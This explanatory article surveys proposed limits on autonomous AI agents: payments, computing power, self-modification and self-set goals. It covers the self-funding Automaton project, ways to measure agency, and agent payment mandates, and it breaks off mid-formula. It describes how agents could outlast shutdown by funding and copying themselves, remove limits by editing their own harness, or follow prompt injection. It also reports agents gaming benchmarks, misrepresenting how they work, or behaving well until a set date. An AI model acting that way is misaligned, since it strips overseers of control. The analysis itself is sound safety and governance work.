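# Limits on AI agency: transactions, computing power, self-modification and self-set goals

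## Autonomous AI agents and the four limits proposed for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using outside software, with limited human involvement. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent asked to book a week in Lisbon for under £900 can search for flights, compare hotels, fill in forms and pay. Companies and individuals now use agents to write software, shop, trade and rent servers, sometimes running them for days at a time.

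Researchers, executives and policy groups have proposed limits on AI agents in four areas: the transactions an agent makes, the computing power and tools it can access, changes to its own code, and the choice of its own goals. Some of these limits are ordinary engineering, like a spending cap on a payment card, while others, like a ban on self-set goals, are hard to define.

### How an agent works

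An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text to take in text and produce text. A model alone cannot send an email or buy anything. To do those things, it needs tools, which are outside functions the agent can call, such as a browser, a code runner, an email account or a payment service. It also needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its loop, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls.

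The harness runs the model in a loop. On each pass, it combines the instructions, the history and the latest results into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns text that either finishes the task or specifies a tool and what to do with it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends everything back. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, gives the example of a user who asks for help baking a good chocolate cake that evening. The model might request a recipe search on one pass, a comparison of grocers on the next, and an order with delivery a few passes later. The model retains nothing between passes, so the harness keeps notes in files or a database and can restore them days later.

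The person who wanted the cake is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from economics, where principal-agent theory studies what happens when someone delegates a task to a party with different incentives and information. A restriction on the agent can be trained into the model, built into the harness or the tool, or enforced by an outsider such as a bank or hosting company. The location matters because an agent that can edit its own harness can also edit any limit stored there.

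Software can have more or less of this character. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They named four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
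- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts over a long horizon.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of this once given a topic, so the person no longer chooses which papers to include. Autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a human deciding or approving each step, corresponds most closely to directness of impact, but it is only part of agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, yet Chan and colleagues say the robots lack agency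 because their actions affect only the product in front of them. Other authors have since built graded scales of autonomy.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) attributes the new risks of agents to the same four characteristics. A chatbot that writes malicious code does harm when a person runs the code, whereas an agent can break into a website on its own. Chan and colleagues insist that a system's agency does not shift responsibility away from humans, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring.

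### Where the proposals come from

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft's AI division, began publicly listing the abilities that worried him in 2023, while promoting his book *The Coming Wave*. In a September interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he named two. The first was autonomy as a design requirement, where engineers give a model the ability to "design its own goals" and to use arbitrary tools without human oversight. The second was recursive self-improvement, in which models "update their own code" and retrain themselves. He estimated that the danger was about a decade away but stressed that this was a rough guess.

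That same month, in Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), he said self-editing code bothered him because it meant "closing the loop on its own agency" and taking the human out. He was less concerned about the big laboratories than about everyone else. By his count, 20 organisations could train really powerful models at the time. He argued that if 200 million people could do so within a decade, someone would try the dangerous version.

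Windows Central's *Microsoft’s AI chief warns future systems may need “military-grade intervention”* gives a longer version of the list, taken from an Instagram post. In the post, Suleyman adds the ability to "accrue its own resources" and predicts that within five to ten years only military-grade intervention could stop a system with all four abilities. His four abilities do not exactly match the four areas of limits, because gathering resources covers both money and computing power, and acting autonomously applies to all four areas. His warning was about the abilities in combination, and he gave no threshold that an engineer or a regulator could test.

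In OpenAI's white paper, Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility among the model developer, who trains the model, the system deployer, who builds and runs the product, and the user. They imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld purchasing authority, and the airline could have required human consent. Because each of them can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

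"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", a 2023 OpenAI paper, proposes seven practices. Deployers or users should test whether an agent suits the task. They should bar some actions outright and require human approval for others, such as a large irreversible payment. Developers should give models cautious defaults, including the assumption that users would rather not spend money. Users should get a record of what the agent did and, where possible, its reasoning. A second AI system should check that record because people will not read all of it. In high-stakes dealings, an identifier should let third parties trace the agent to someone accountable. The user should always be able to shut down the agent and any further agents it has started.

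Shavit and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the practices they proposed. A person who must approve many actions will approve them quickly and badly. An agent barred from an action can email a human and persuade them to take it. Text that an attacker plants to hijack an agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it. The white paper's omissions matter more for what came later. It assumes that humans define an agent's goals, and none of its seven practices deals with an agent that rewrites its own code. It offers early forms of the limits on transactions and tools, but very little on self-modification and self-set goals.

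### Why the limits come as a set

An agent can get around each limit if another is missing. An agent with money can buy computing power and use it to run more copies of itself. Self-modification changes the system that somebody tested and approved, and a self-set goal changes the system's purpose. If one hosting company caps the servers an agent may rent but nobody restricts its payments, the agent can rent more from another company. If the operator puts a spending cap in the harness but lets the agent edit the harness, the agent can remove the cap.

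Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, work through the case of an agent that pays its own way. Such an agent is self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model calls) + C(outside tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

An agent that earns less than it costs to run depends on a human sponsor, who can stop funding it. Once its income covers its costs, withdrawing the sponsor's money no longer halts it, but shutting down its server still does. If the agent can also rent new servers and move its keys and memory to them, shutting down servers fails too, provided it makes copies faster than people remove them. If it can also rewrite its strategies and code, it can adapt to the next countermeasure.

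Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose developers fix the top-level objective, such as survival or steady revenue. They treat agents that change their objectives as a separate and poorly understood problem. Agents with fixed goals can still be dangerous. An agent whose goal is to make money may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. A rule about who chooses the goal would not cover this case, which is a good reason not to rely on the limit on self-set goals alone.

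### A worked example: Automaton

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source agent meant to pay for its own servers from its earnings. The README, the project's public description, states that "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

On its first run, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to get a key to Conway's cloud services. It then starts acting on a genesis prompt, a seed instruction written by its human creator. On every pass of the loop, the model receives its identity, credit balance and history. It can use a Linux machine, register internet domains, buy model time and make payments. As the balance falls, the harness switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. Near zero, the agent enters a last-resort mode that the README describes as "seeking any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. A successful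 agent can rent another machine, fund a new wallet, write a genesis prompt for a copy and start it running.

The wallet removes a human step that Suleyman had assumed was necessary. In 2023 he proposed a test in which an AI turns $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. He told 80,000 Hours that this was plausible within two years if a human registered the company and managed the bank account.

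Conway Research describes safeguards alongside the powers, and they line up with the four limits as follows.

| What the agent can do | Limit it would breach | What the designers built in |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a wallet and pay without approval | Transactions | Written rules against fraud and spam; no spending cap in the README |
| Rent servers and run models with no human account | Computing power and tools | Cheaper models as funds fall, a full stop at zero |
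| Start and fund copies of itself | Computing power, transactions | A record of parentage; the same written rules in every copy |
| Edit its source code and install tools while running | Self-modification | A log of every change, rate limits, protected files, audit rights for the creator |
| Write a copy's instructions and revise its own identity file | Self-set goals | A human-written first prompt; a rule against harm that outranks every other objective |

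The last row is the hardest to judge. A human gives the original agent its instruction, and the pressure to keep paying the bills comes from the designers, so neither is a self-set goal. A copy differs because software wrote its instruction, possibly without any human seeing it. The identity file, which Conway Research presents as the agent "writing who it is becoming", might change an agent's aims over time or might have no effect on them.

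An agent with a healthy income never reaches the stop at zero, so the safeguard that looks firmest weakens as the agent succeeds. The written rules form a "constitution" of three ranked laws: never harm, earn your existence through honest work, and never deceive but owe nothing to strangers. The agent may not edit the file that holds them. However, COAI Research's *Position*, a critique from an AI safety group, points out that the system's own code enforces this protection, and that the agent can modify the code everywhere else. A log that the agent keeps about itself has the same weakness. COAI would move the record of changes to an outside ledger and cap the money and computing power that any one agent or family of copies may hold.

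COAI also objects to the incentive an agent has to cheat when it is nearly out of funds. The agent is told to look for any revenue while a separate text forbids cheating, and COAI expects it to break the rules under pressure. COAI has not shown this experimentally on Automaton, but it also found no outside tests in the project showing that the rules hold. It concedes that the versions it examined probably could not do serious harm. That assessment cannot be relied on for long, because the model can be replaced and there are now stronger models than those of early 2026.

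Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, attacked the whole direction of this work. According to ForkLog, he wrote that lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world because it yields junk today and raises the risk of irreversible harm with more powerful AI. Wen's defence, in an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), is that such agents are safer when people build them in the open, where a community can watch them evolve.

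Open code makes the system only partly transparent. The third law tells agents to guard their reasoning and strategy, so an outsider can read the program and still not know what a given agent is doing. The program also relies on servers that supply models, payments and machines. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an unsigned post on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, describes these servers as closed and under Conway's control. If that is right, Conway can switch off the "sovereign" agent.

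### Claims and earnings

Conway's slogan is that Automaton is the first AI that can "earn its own existence", but the public evidence of earnings falls well short of that claim. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch, but registration does not show that an agent kept running or earned any money. Speculators also briefly pushed a token named after the project above $11 million in market value, which is not evidence that the agents earned anything.

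Wen said that thousands of agents were running. According to TBPN Digest, he also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. So in those first days a human sponsor was still paying at least part of the bill, which self-funding is supposed to make unnecessary. He was vague about which strategies made money, saying that agents with a profitable method do not advertise it, any more than human traders do.

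In the blog post *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis describes more than 230 hours on Conway's cloud. The post is signed by an agent called Fortune Cat, but it is unverified and a person could have written it. According to the post, the agent had about $7.61 in credits left and had started 371 worker agents, all of which had since stopped. The post recommends earning income from reader tips on articles and from paid services, but gives no income figure.

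Buying servers and copying software onto them appears to be easier for AI agents than earning money. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a system that spends real Bitcoin on servers from a third-party marketplace and sets up a new instance on each. The paper calls it the first self-replicating economic agent to do so, seven months after Conway's own claim to a first. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cited a test built from real freelance projects, on which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. The test used 2025 agents, and stronger models have appeared since.

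More recent evidence comes from iLands, another company whose agents run on a budget that drains as they work. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen emails from iLands agents to his newsroom in six weeks, most of them offering articles or odd services and pleading for cash. One agent, with a profile picture of what looked like a child, reported no orders in 26 days. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, did buy an essay from an agent, which he contacted after a philosopher at Google DeepMind posted about a similar email. But he was paying for the novelty, so his purchase is a poor guide to what such agents could earn once it fades.

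## Measuring how much agency a system has

A regulator who wanted to cap the agency of a system like Automaton would first need a way to measure it, but researchers disagree on what to measure. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition even of an agent. Some researchers use "agency" for how strongly a system pursues its goals, others for what its tools let it do, and one for a power that belongs to whoever sets the goal.

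Four proposed measures come closest to being usable in a rule: a reading of the model's internal state, a count of the steps it takes without a human, a level based on the human's role, and a profile of eight kinds of autonomy.

### Reading agency from inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that most tests of agents measure how well a system completes tasks, which mixes up agency with intelligence. They want to measure agency separately, along three dimensions:

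- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next.
- Independent operation: how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking a human.
- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approaches fail.

They would read all three from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The technique, representation engineering, has four steps:

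1. Researchers collect texts that show a trait strongly and texts that show it weakly, such as an agent that guesses a customer's shoe size and one that asks.
2. They run the texts through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. They train a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the trait is present.
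4. To change the trait, they add a multiple of a direction v to the activations h while the model runs: h ← h + αv. A larger α pushes harder.

Boddy and Joseph call their version "agency sliders". An operator would choose a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension, and a controller would adjust α until the probe's reading matched. Setting α to 1 would shift the reading by one standard deviation on a standard set of tests. They expect this scaling to make a given setting mean the same thing on every model.

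They report no experiment of their own and follow the approach of *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Chen, Wu and colleagues probed a chatbot's internal representation of the user's age, gender, education and social class. The probes identified these traits in invented conversations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A second set of probes was slightly less accurate but worked better for steering, changing the chatbot's answers as intended on 93% to 100% of 30 questions per trait. Steering also had side effects. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before.

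A user's age is a simpler target than persistence, which only shows over many steps. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) came closer to testing the sliders by steering five traits of an agent across 1,800 runs. Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were requests for the user's help. Moderate steering towards autonomy cut these requests from 1.04 per task to 0.12 and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. With much stronger steering, the agent stopped making tool calls at all.

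Yap could not steer persistence at any strength, but the test was weak because it measured persistence by the number of turns and each run lasted at most five. All five directions mainly changed the agent's willingness to act without asking, which is a more serious problem for the sliders. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure should have low independence and high persistence, but an operator cannot set that combination if both sliders change the same disposition.

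Yap also found that a probe can measure a trait accurately without identifying its cause. The probes for risk-taking and eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate, but only the tool-use direction could be used to steer the agent.

Linear probes may also miss a lot. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model walk through mazes and tried to recover its internal map. A linear probe identified the squares with 39% accuracy, against 76% for a small neural network. Looking inside the model was still useful, because someone who saw only its behaviour could have mistaken a bad map for weak pursuit of the goal. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the recovered map, though some of these probably matched by chance, since there were only four possible moves.

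The claim that slider settings would mean the same thing everywhere also looks doubtful. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that the same steering has a different effect in a chat than in an agent's loop, and that the direction of the difference varies between models. Boddy and Joseph plan to train their probes on multi-step tasks, which should help, but each harness might still need its own calibration. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), steering can also make a model misbehave in new ways.

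Boddy and Joseph propose four regulatory uses for measurements of agency. Regulators would make developers test high-risk agents before release, including under attack, and would allow less agency in sensitive fields. Insurers would charge more for systems with high agency. Governments would set a hard ceiling on agency and ban anyone from developing or deploying an agent above it. The ceiling would require the most accurate measurement, because a small error could ban a safe product or allow a dangerous one. Boddy and Joseph do not suggest a value for the ceiling.

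### Counting steps instead of computing power

Some existing rules use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model's training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (words or pieces of words). For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

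Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well. He objects that agents gain much of their ability after training, by reasoning and searching while they work. Better data and methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so any threshold goes out of date. Training compute stays the same when an operator gives the model a browser and a wallet and lets it run for a week.

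Osogami also rejects inference compute, the computing power an agent uses while working, for four reasons:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with it.
- Several people can run copies of one agent in parallel, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut.
- An agent can store results and reuse them later, so it is unclear where one run ends.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search.

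Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent takes in a row without a human. If all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have proved to have very low risk, the agent may take T in a row. Companies would file three things with a regulator: the actions the agent may take, the limit and how actions count towards it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. He is concerned about human extinction and intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

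A tool log makes it easy to count an agent's actions, but evidence about how the agent could behave is much harder to get. An agent with ten possible actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, so a company can only test a sample. Osogami warns that an agent might behave well until a set date and then change.

The count also ignores the size of each action, so orders for £2 and £20,000 each add one. To address this, Osogami would remove dangerous actions from the permitted list beforehand, which means his approach relies heavily on limits on tools. When agents pass work to one another, he would count their actions together. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

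### Levels based on the human's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for undersea robots and the later levels for self-driving cars. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which depend on what the user does:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
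2. Collaborator: both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can watch and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, since a developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent at any level of autonomy. They define agency separately, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. This capacity depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision has high autonomy but low agency.

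They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find the level, testers would first give the agent tasks with no human help. If it failed, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. This test partly undermines the idea behind it, because a clumsy agent that never asks for anything would fail alone, need a lot of help and receive a low level, even though its developer had built it to act without supervision.

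The "user" can also be another AI agent, so a level 1 certificate could describe an agent that takes all its instructions from software, with no human involved.

Other scales grade agents by what they are allowed to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it can act and delegate authority to other agents. A shopping agent could be at A3 for small orders, which it places itself, and at A2 for large ones, which need approval.

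Highly autonomous systems are not necessarily high-risk. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Automated system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but the results suggest that a cap on autonomy alone would restrict many low-risk systems.

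### Eight kinds of autonomy

Donnat (2026), in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, gives agency to the principal: it is the capacity to set goals and define boundaries. Autonomy is the agent's independence in carrying out the work, and she divides it into eight dimensions:

- Perception: choosing what data to take in.
- Modelling: interpreting the data.
- Planning: working out a sequence of actions.
- Decision-making: settling trade-offs.
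- Execution: carrying out actions that change something.
- Orchestration: creating and managing other agents.
- Memory: deciding what to store and retrieve.
- Learning: updating its own parameters or policies.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, draw on philosophy and computer science to reach a similar view. They list seven capacities, from representing the environment to acting without outside control, and recommend comparing systems' profiles across these capacities because a single scale cannot rank the systems.

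Donnat scores an imagined stock-trading agent as high on perception, modelling and planning, moderate on decision-making, execution and memory, and low on orchestration and learning. At first, limits set by its owner and the trading platform contain it. Then the owner lifts the position limits and lets the agent trade derivatives, while regulators let software enter binding contracts and clearing houses accept its orders directly. Each change looks reasonable alone, but together they let the agent take on obligations faster than people can check them.

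Donnat would therefore base an agent's access on its profile. One of her sample rules denies credit to an agent that can create or coordinate other agents, unless a human co-signs. The scores are only words such as "high" and "moderate", and she leaves open how to convert them into testable thresholds.

### One purchasing agent, four verdicts

Suppose a café owner tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked for £2,000 a month. Each night the agent makes 40 tool calls to check supplies, search the web and place orders, and three of those calls are purchases. The payment tool blocks any order above £200 until the owner approves it, and such an order comes up every tenth night. The agent keeps notes on suppliers, cannot retrain itself and works alone.

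The table scores this agent, then shows what happens if the owner removes the approval rule or instead lets the agent start helper agents.

| Measure | Original agent | No approval rule | Helper agents allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal readings | Unknown until someone builds the probes | No change if the model never sees the rule | A separate reading for each helper |
| Steps without a human | 30 purchases or 400 tool calls, depending on what counts | No upper limit | Higher, because the helpers' steps count too |
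| User's role | Level 4, approver | Level 5 if the owner only watches | Still level 4 for the owner |
| Eight-part profile | High perception and planning; moderate execution; low orchestration and learning | Execution and decision-making rise; the sample credit rule does not apply | Orchestration rises; the sample credit rule applies |

Removing the approval rule breaks any cap on steps and moves the agent up a level, but it might not change the internal readings. Allowing helpers doesn't change the user's role, but it triggers Donnat's credit rule. None of the four scores includes the £2,000 budget. Donnat deals with money through separate boundaries that the owner or the payment platform sets, and the other three measures would give the same result for a budget of £2 million.

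### The same model in a different harness

Anthropic holds that a model has no single level of autonomy to measure, and describes autonomy as emerging from the model, the user and the product together. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not stopped supervising.

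The agent's longest stretches of work without stopping (the top 0.1% of turns) also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. These figures cover one company's product, and time is an imperfect measure because a faster model does the same work in fewer minutes.

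Experiments on persistence support the objection more directly. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested agents on coding tasks that required a set number of completed items. The agents finished none of the tasks with ordinary controllers in the harness, but finished 37.5% to 41.7% with a controller that tracked progress and sent them back to unfinished work.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) offers a likely explanation. In its controlled tests, the model chose its next operation mostly by rereading the goal in its text. A harness that keeps the goal and the remaining work in that text could therefore make an agent more persistent without changing the model.

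The objection is decisive against any score attached to a model alone, including a slider reading from a different harness, but much weaker against a measure of the whole deployment. Feng and colleagues' certificate covers the model, prompts, tools and environment. It lapses when any of them changes, so the deployment has to be tested repeatedly. An agent that edits its own harness could quickly invalidate its certificate.

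Evaluators can use fewer resources by reading the harness's code without running it, as Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) did in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. They found a project that consistently overrode a default setting so that agents ran code outside a protected environment. They acknowledge that traits that come from the model or appear only at runtime may require other measures.

### Gaming the measure

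A legal cap on measured agency would give companies a reason to lower the score without lowering the risk. Lassiter and Bent note that agents already exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores and that testers rarely catch them.

Step counts are the easiest measure of agency to manipulate. The developer of a café's AI agent could combine 30 purchases into one tool called "restock", which would count as a single action. Osogami lets companies define the actions and how to count them, so a regulator would have to check each definition.

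When levels of agency are based on the user's role, an agent stays at level 4 even if its owner clicks "approve" without reading. Feng and colleagues recognise this danger and point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none. Donnat's profile depends on honest information about how the agent works, and she warns that agents may misrepresent this.

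Boddy and Joseph argue that internal readings are harder to fake, because an agent can choose its words more easily than its activations. This helps more against a deceptive agent than against a developer, who could retrain the model until the probe gave a low reading. This matters because, as Yap's results show, a probe can be accurate and still miss what drives the behaviour.

Continued checks after release would make gaming harder. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn each level of autonomy for a type of task and lose it automatically if their results worsen in later tests or real use. Having someone other than the developer count an agent's actions also helps. A bank can see the number and size of the café agent's payments, however the developer defines an action. These records measure spending rather than agency, but a regulator can audit them today.

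## Spending limits set by users and companies

Spending limits avoid most of these measurement problems because payment companies already count money to the cent. The limits are usually set in a mandate, a signed record of what a user or company has authorised an agent to buy, with an expiry date. Google, Visa, Mastercard, Coinbase and Amazon have all published systems for agent payments since 2025. Users and companies choose the limits in these systems, though governments also have rules, such as registration for some wallet providers.

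### One purchase, from instruction to receipt

Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates the current version, 0.2, to April 2026. AP2 produces signed evidence that a card network, bank or cryptocurrency system can check before paying, but it does not move money itself.

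AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for an agent that buys a pair of gold trainers after its user has gone offline. The purchase has six steps:

1. **Mandate.** The agent drafts one document that names the trainers and the shop, and another that limits the payment to $200. A "trusted surface", a screen with no language model behind it, shows both to the user. The user confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen signs the documents. They expire after an hour and work only with this agent's cryptographic key.
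2. **Proposal.** The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the item and its price, $199. The agent then signs a second pair of documents that tie the payment to that exact basket.
3. **Check.** The company that holds the user's card details compares $199 with the $200 limit and the shop with the permitted list.
4. **Credential.** If everything matches, that company releases a payment token for this purchase, so the agent never needs the card number.
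5. **Settlement.** The shop checks the basket against the mandate. Its payment processor checks the token and takes the money.
6. **Receipt and log.** The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt containing a hash, a short code computed from the authorisation that changes if anyone alters it.

If the user is present, they approve the finished basket and its exact price instead. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user approved and what the shop sold. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the dispute process to others.

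One weakness of the first step is that the agent writes the draft. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the user has to notice the mistake on the screen, because every later check compares the purchase with the signed mandate, not with the user's original request.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Ordinary code performs the checks and always gives the same answer for the same input. The main reason for this design is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or message and the model follows it as an instruction. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible, so it treats every model and agent as a potential attacker.

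If the $200 limit were only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a product page could include hidden text with a false notice that the user had raised the limit to $2,000, and the model might act on it. The hidden text wouldn't affect a program that only compares the purchase amount with the limit, because the program doesn't read the page.

This check limits the damage from a bad decision without improving the decision. A hijacked agent can still buy the worst item at the highest price its mandate allows. The agent's signing key also needs protection, so AP2 suggests keeping it in ordinary code that inspects each authorisation before signing. The log needs protection too, and HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* warns against relying on agent code to record its own actions, as Automaton did.

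A check outside the model can still be run by the company that provides the agent. AP2 allows one company to run the agent, the trusted screen and the system that stores card details. Under one of its two trust arrangements, the agent's provider signs the mandate and shops rely on the provider's assurance that the user agreed. This protects the user from a hijacked model, but much less from a careless or dishonest provider.

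### What each system can limit

**AP2** has the longest list of limits. Its Payment Mandate defines limits on the size of a payment, the total budget, the payees, the payment methods, the dates and how often the agent may pay. The checkout mandate adds limits on shops and individual items. Neither defines a limit by category, such as "groceries only". Developers can define their own, but a company that does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed, so a custom grocery limit would block purchases at every shop that had not adopted it.

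The specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment in cents, so the trainers' $200 limit appears as 20000. But another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A developer who copied the wrong example could set a limit a hundred times too low or too high.

**Visa**'s Intelligent Commerce scheme covers credit, debit and prepaid cards. Visa registers the agents, replaces the card number with a token and has the consumer approve the purchase instructions. According to Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, a guide to a pilot version, each instruction must contain an amount above which the payment should be declined, an end time and a written description. A preferred merchant, a quantity and a repeat schedule are optional, and there is no field for a category.

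The *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) from Cybersource, a payments company owned by Visa, gives the example of a customer who wants well-rated men's black running shoes in size 10.5 for up to $150. The price limit can go in the amount field. The colour, size and ratings have no dedicated fields, so they would have to go in the description, where a fixed rule cannot easily check them.

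**Mastercard** has a similar scheme, Agent Pay. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced an open standard for the scheme's mandates, developed with Google. The draft, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), lets an agent acting alone use the user's authorisation for between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent's signature on the final purchase is valid for about five minutes. Software enforces the amount, payee and merchant, but brand, colour and size are only informative. The draft's sample request is for a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. If the mandate did not list exact products, an agent could buy a child's racket for $290 and pass every enforced check.

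**x402** is for purchases too small for cards. As HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Technical deep dive* (2026) explains, a card payment can carry a fixed fee of about $0.30, which is six times the price of a five-cent data lookup. Coinbase launched x402 in 2025 to make such payments in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency. The name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required":

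1. The agent requests a page or a piece of data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address.
3. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of that amount to that address, valid for a short time.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.
5. The server, or a company working for it, checks the signature, submits the transfer and delivers the data.

In the x402 payment protocol, each signature fixes an amount, a recipient and a time window. But x402 keeps no running total, so an agent allowed to sign five-cent payments can keep signing them unless the wallet stops it.

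**Amazon's AgentCore Payments** supplies that total. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes a preview in which a developer connects a Coinbase or Stripe wallet and Amazon's cloud service handles the x402 exchange. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, each session has an expiry time and an optional spending limit, for example $100 over 60 minutes. The service denies further payments once the session expires or reaches its limit. The session has no setting for merchants or categories.

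An agent that could open new sessions could renew its own budget, so the developer has to withhold that permission. Developers can easily overlook this because AWS also offers a tool that lets an AI coding agent set up the payment account and the session.

| System | Amount | Merchant | Category | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Per payment and in total | Permitted shops and payees | None defined, but developers can add one | Expiry, date range, frequency |
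| Visa | Decline threshold | Optional preferred merchant | No field | End time, repeat schedule |
| Mastercard's draft | Permitted range | Approved merchants and payees | Not among the enforced limits | Expiry, up to 30 days |
| x402 | Exact amount of each payment | Recipient's address | No | Short validity window |
| AgentCore Payments | Optional total per session | No session setting | No session setting | Session expiry |

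The lack of category limits matters less for cards, because many card issuers can already block whole types of merchant. These blocks are crude because they can't distinguish between products sold by the same merchant, such as vegetables and gift cards at a supermarket.

### A mandate for $10 a task and $2 a provider

Suppose a researcher lets an agent spend $10 on a task and no more than $2 with any one data provider. Let S be the total spent so far and Sⱼ the amount spent with provider j. The payment system approves a new payment p only if both conditions hold:

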